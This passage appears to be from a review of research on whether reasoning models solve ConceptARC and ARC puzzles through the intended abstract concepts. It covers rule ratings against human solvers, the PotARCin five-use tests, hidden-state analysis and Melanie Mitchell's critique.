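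Faulty tasks probably explain few of the models' errors. On 69% of the tasks, each of the ten test inputs was solved by at least one model. That is three times the share of tasks that Qwen3.5-27B completed alone. Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small network, VARC, from scratch on the demonstrations. With three demonstrations per task, it solved 18% of the test inputs. With 24, it solved 77% of the inputs and got all ten right on 58% of the tasks, which is better than any of the reasoning models. VARC's task was different, because it had trained on the same rules it was tested on. Still, its improvement shows that most of the tasks follow a rule that a program can learn, and that three demonstrations may be too few to exclude rules that are only partly right.

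Exposure, harder tasks and inconsistent application could all have contributed, and the published scores don't show how much each did. The most useful next step would be to give a few dozen of the new tasks to people, which would take little effort. If people solved about the same share of these as of the original tasks, the case for exposure would be much stronger.

### ConceptARC beside ARC

Scores on ARC have also risen. At the end of 2024, o3-preview, an early version of o3, scored 76% at low effort and 88% at high effort on 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks. By 17 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 95.8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3, where the solver has to explore interactive environments without being told the rules or the goal. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the 100% score required a special test set-up. ConceptARC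 scores for these newest models do not appear to be public.

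## Whether right answers rest on the intended concepts

A solver can produce the right grid using a rule unrelated to the concept the task was built around, and accuracy scores cannot show this. Beger and colleagues therefore examined the rules that o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stated along with their grids, and compared them with those people wrote in the 2023 experiment.

### Rating the rules

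The raters sorted the rules into three classes, using the ConceptARC designers' rules as a reference. An intended rule fits the demonstrations using the concept the designers had in mind, an unintended rule fits them through some other pattern, and an incorrect rule does not fit them. One rater judged each rule, a second reviewed the judgement, and the team discussed disputed cases.

As a check, four raters independently judged the same 192 rules. Pairs of raters agreed on 84.8% of the rules on average. Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, averaged 0.70. That is respectable for judgements of this kind, but the raters disagreed often enough that differences of a few points between models mean little.

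The rule a model states might also not be the one it used to reach its answer. The team checked whether each stated rule matched the model's grid. On the text version, 92% to 98% of them did, depending on the model, so the rules usually described even the wrong answers accurately. But if an intended and an unintended rule would both produce the same grid, a match doesn't show which one the model used.

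### Four rules for one puzzle

In one task, the grid holds several objects and the solver must remove the highest and the lowest. One participant wrote, "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only." Claude gave much the same rule, and the raters classified both rules as intended.

Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. The raters classed this rule as unintended rather than incorrect because it fits the demonstrations, but it produced the wrong grid for the test input. o3 proposed removing all the smallest objects, which is incorrect because it does not fit all the demonstrations.

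In another task, an unintended rule gave the right answer. The solver has to output the colour at the middle of the input as a single cell. Claude's rule was to find the least common colours, sort their numbers and take the second smallest, which happened to be the colour in the middle.

### How often the rule was the intended one

The main comparison uses runs at medium effort with Python available. About 27% of o3's right answers on the text version came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The table gives the figures in per cent. The last column, which is not in the paper but is calculated from its data, is accuracy multiplied by the share of right answers that had an intended rule.

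| Solver | First-guess accuracy | Right answers: intended rule | Right answers: unintended rule | Right answers: incorrect rule | Right answers: unclassified rule | All test inputs: right grid and intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (text) | 75.6 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0 | 55 |
| Claude (text) | 55.0 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 | 44 |
| Gemini (text) | 60.4 | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0 | 44 |
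| People (images) | 73 | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 | 54 to 68 |

The figure for people is a range because 19% of their rules were missing or too unclear to classify. People solved 54% of all test inputs with the intended concept if none of those rules was intended (0.73 × 0.740), 68% if all of them were (0.73 × 0.928), and about 67% if they were intended as often as the rules that the raters could classify.

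On this measure, people are between 0 and 13 percentage points ahead of o3, probably closer to 13. Comparing 7% with 27% therefore overstates the difference across all test inputs. Claude and Gemini score well below people under any assumption.

The calculation leaves out people who found the concept but made a mistake in the grid, because the 2023 experiment kept rules only for right answers. Many of people's first errors were probably slips, so counting the rules behind them would widen the gap again. Counting the rules behind o3's errors would add little to its score, because only 9% of its wrong grids came with an intended rule.

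A model's rule for a puzzle also changes from run to run. When Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 test inputs, the overall share of each class of rule stayed about the same, but all three rules for a test input fell into the same class only about 55% of the time. An unintended rule on one run therefore doesn't mean that the model can't grasp the concept. Across all the text runs, at least one of the three models stated the intended rule for 454 of the 480 test inputs, while at least one person did so for 476.

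### Whether an unintended rule matters

Beger and colleagues stress that an unintended rule is not an error, because it fits the demonstrations, which are the only evidence the solver has. But their data suggest that a solver using such a rule is more likely to get the grid wrong. Across the ratings for right and wrong grids combined, o3's grid was right about 96% of the time when its rule was intended and only about 55% of the time when its rule was unintended. Some of this difference may arise because harder tasks produce more unintended rules.

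Some unintended rules are clearly narrow. In one "Top and Bottom 3D" task, the solver has to find the lowest shape in a stack. Claude instead chose the colour with the lowest density, meaning the number of cells of that colour divided by the area of the smallest rectangle that contains them. This rule works on all three test inputs, but it would fail if a sparse shape lay on top of a solid one. On this concept, 71% of the models' rules that fitted the demonstrations were unintended, compared with an average of 30% across concepts.

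Other cases are open to dispute. In a task on "Inside and Outside", Gemini's rule was to remove a magenta cell if it touched a black area that reached the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues list this rule as a substitute for the concept of containment. But "connected to the edge" is a reasonable definition of "outside", and it works for closed containers of any shape. A different rater might well have classified the rule as intended.

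### Colours and digits

People saw colours, so they could not have used the number patterns that the models sometimes relied on. They might have taken the same shortcuts if they had been given digits. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this, but reply that they are questioning a different claim, that high scores on this text format show humanlike abstraction. The reply is fair for that claim, but the comparison with people is still uneven.

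The ratings for the image version are a partial check, because there the models saw colours too, although they still answered in digits. About 19% of o3's right answers on images came with an unintended rule, almost the same as the 21% on text, which suggests that digits are not the main source of its unintended rules. The evidence is weak, because o3 solved only about 140 test inputs from images, and misreading an image can lead to a rule that looks like a shortcut.

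When given the tasks as images, the models found the concept more often than their accuracy suggests. o3 stated an intended rule for 40.0% of the test inputs but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. The difference was larger for Gemini (23.5% versus 5.8%) and smaller for Claude (14.4% versus 6.9%).

Beger and colleagues also counted words in the rules that accompanied right answers. People more often used words for objects, such as "shape" or "square", while the models more often used words such as "row", "cell" and "value". The researchers interpret this as a sign that models rely less on the idea of an object. But a solver that receives rows of digits would naturally describe them as rows and values, so the count alone is weak evidence for that interpretation.

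### Human strategies as the standard

Even if the ratings were perfectly reliable, the designers' concepts might not be the right standard. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024) criticise "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model lacks real competence whenever it solves a problem differently from people. In their example, a model that has learned a general method of addition is competent even if the method is not a human one, whereas a model that has memorised a huge table of sums is not, because it cannot handle sums outside the table. They argue that researchers may start from human abilities but should not require a model's abilities to resemble them.

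On this view, a rule should be judged by how widely it works. Claude's density rule works narrowly and Gemini's edge rule works widely, yet both count as unintended. The 21% of o3's right answers that came with unintended rules probably includes both kinds, but Beger and colleagues do not report how many of each. The 55% success rate suggests that many were narrow.

Beger and colleagues accept that unfamiliar forms of reasoning can be useful, for example in finding patterns in protein sequences, but argue that models need human concepts to generalise and explain themselves in ways people can follow. This is a good reason to want a model that works with people to use the intended rules, but it does not show that a model without them cannot reason abstractly.

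### Symbols in place of digits

GPT-5.2's accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 fell by about 14 percentage points when symbols replaced ARC's digits. Beger and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's training on ARC tasks written in digits. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, its accuracy fell from about 23% to between 13% and 17%. They call the experiment preliminary.

At least two other explanations are possible. Symbols have no natural order, so the change also removed any shortcut based on larger and smaller numbers. Or punctuation may be harder for the model to process. Millière and Rathkopf would call this an auxiliary task demand, a difficulty that lowers the score but is not part of the ability under test.

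The dispute over letter strings was about the same issue. As Millière and Rathkopf recount, Webb and his colleagues replied to Lewis and Mitchell that puzzles with a reordered alphabet required counting letter positions, which the models did poorly without a tool such as Python. On that account, the models failed because they were weak at counting, not at analogy. People did cope with the altered alphabets, but nobody has tested people on ARC grids written as symbols.

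Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would help to separate the explanations for the ARC result. If 3 stood for black and 0 for green, the model would still see familiar digits, but the usual colour code would no longer apply. If accuracy fell about as much as it did with symbols, that would suggest the model relied on training with that code. Little or no fall would suggest that the cause was the symbols themselves or the loss of number order. GPT-5.2 solved about two-thirds of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks in symbols, so most of its success did not depend on the digits.

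### Five uses of one rule

Someone who has grasped a rule should be able to do more with it than transform one grid. In *PotARCin*, published in September 2026, Beger and colleagues test five further uses of the rule behind an ARC task:

- writing a program that carries out the rule;
- judging which of five new pairs of grids follow it;
- making up a new pair;
- repairing a faulty pair;
- working back from an output to a possible input.

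Each test starts in a new session, so the model cannot see its earlier answers.

On the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1, five recent models gave the right grid for 63% to 89% of the tasks but passed all five tests on only 21% to 58%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 gave the right grid about equally often (89% and 88%), but Gemini passed all five tests on 58% of the tasks and Claude on 38%. On P-ARC, a set of 50 new tasks written by the team, the models gave the right grid for 17% to 64% of the tasks and passed all five tests on 1% to 8%.

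Requiring five passes lowers any score, as requiring ten right answers per task did on ConceptARC-100. Beger and colleagues multiplied each model's five separate scores to estimate its score if the passes were independent. For Gemini on ARC-AGI-1, the estimate was 40%, but the actual score was 58%. The actual score should exceed the estimate when some tasks are easier than others.

They also checked whether five different tests reveal more failures than the same test repeated five times. On 20 tasks where GPT-5.4 had already passed everything, five different tests exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, against 20.2% for five tests of the same kind, so repetition alone would have exposed most of the failures. When the test of making up a new pair is excluded, the two figures are almost equal, at 15.0% and 14.4%.

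The team did not measure how people do on the five tests. They kept a P-ARC task if at least one colleague other than its author could solve it in the ordinary way. People would surely fail some of the five tests too, so the low scores cannot show how far the models fall short of human understanding.

Beger and colleagues emphasize cases where a model had written a correct program. On ARC-AGI-1, the program agreed with the model's answer on another test 99.1% of the time when that answer was right, and only 21.1% of the time when it was wrong. They conclude that models often contradict rules they have stated correctly. But a wrong answer must nearly always contradict a correct program, whoever gives it. The two can agree mainly because a program counted as correct if it passed the task's original examples, and it could still fail on new ones.

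These cases show that a model can state a rule correctly in one session and misapply it in another. Some of this inconsistency is ordinary variation between runs. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 tasks in one run and 188 in the next, but it did so in both runs on only 146. The models mostly ran at low reasoning effort, and more effort might have made them more consistent.

### Inside the models

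All of this evidence comes from what models write. Mondorf and colleagues instead examined hidden states, the lists of numbers that a language model computes at each layer. They gave models three demonstrations from each ConceptARC-100 task and recorded the state at the end of the third. They measured how often two tasks with the same label had more similar states than two tasks with different labels. A score of 50% would mean the states do not group tasks by that label.

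In Qwen3.5-27B, the early layers grouped tasks mainly by the layout of the scene. By layer 39, the strongest grouping was by action, such as recolouring or removing objects, with a score of 73.4%. The scores were 64.5% for ConceptARC's sixteen concepts, 62.5% for layout and 57.7% for the selector, which picks out the part to change. When Mondorf and colleagues compared only visually similar tasks, the score for action fell slightly, to 71.6%, which suggests that the grouping was not simply due to tasks with the same action looking alike.

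The model therefore seems to represent recolouring as a single action across quite different scenes, which is a form of abstraction. The evidence that it represents ConceptARC's own concepts is weaker. Half of those concepts are themselves actions, so the grouping by action may account for some of the 64.5%.

Mondorf and colleagues caution that the evidence is correlational, because they have not shown that the model uses these groupings to solve tasks. They suggest altering the model's hidden state on a task to resemble those from another group and checking whether its answer changes to match. They also recorded the hidden states before the model started its written reasoning, so the recordings may miss concepts it works out later.

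### Mitchell's view of the evidence

In her December 2024 blog post *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, Mitchell called o3's ARC performance "quite amazing". She objected to the amount of computation, since at the high setting o3 made 1,024 attempts at each task and submitted the most common answer. She also noted that OpenAI had trained o3 on 300 of the public ARC tasks, and wondered how much that had helped.

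Mitchell's main question was whether o3 had used the kind of abstraction that ARC was meant to measure. She compared o3 with a program that had mastered the video game Breakout but did far worse once researchers moved the paddle up a few pixels. She wanted to see whether such systems could handle variations on a task and use the same concepts outside ARC. She also called for studies of how they work internally and whether they can explain their reasoning in terms of the intended abstractions. She did not say what results would persuade her.

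The later studies address most of this list. The rule ratings examine explanations, *PotARCin* tests new examples of each task, and the work on hidden states looks at internal workings. Mitchell co-wrote the first two and lists them as due to appear at NeurIPS 2026, a major AI conference. None of the three studies tests whether a model that can use "inside and outside" in a grid can also use it in a different kind of problem.

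Mitchell discussed the rule ratings in a keynote at NeurIPS 2025, which she wrote up as *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. She said that, among right answers, about 70% of the models' rules and 90% of people's were the intended ones. She urged researchers to doubt their own hypotheses as well as other people's, and to design control experiments that could rule out other explanations. Her example was Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic until a psychologist showed that it was reading the questioner's face. For her own group's studies, such controls would include giving people the puzzles in digits and having them take the five *PotARCin* tests.
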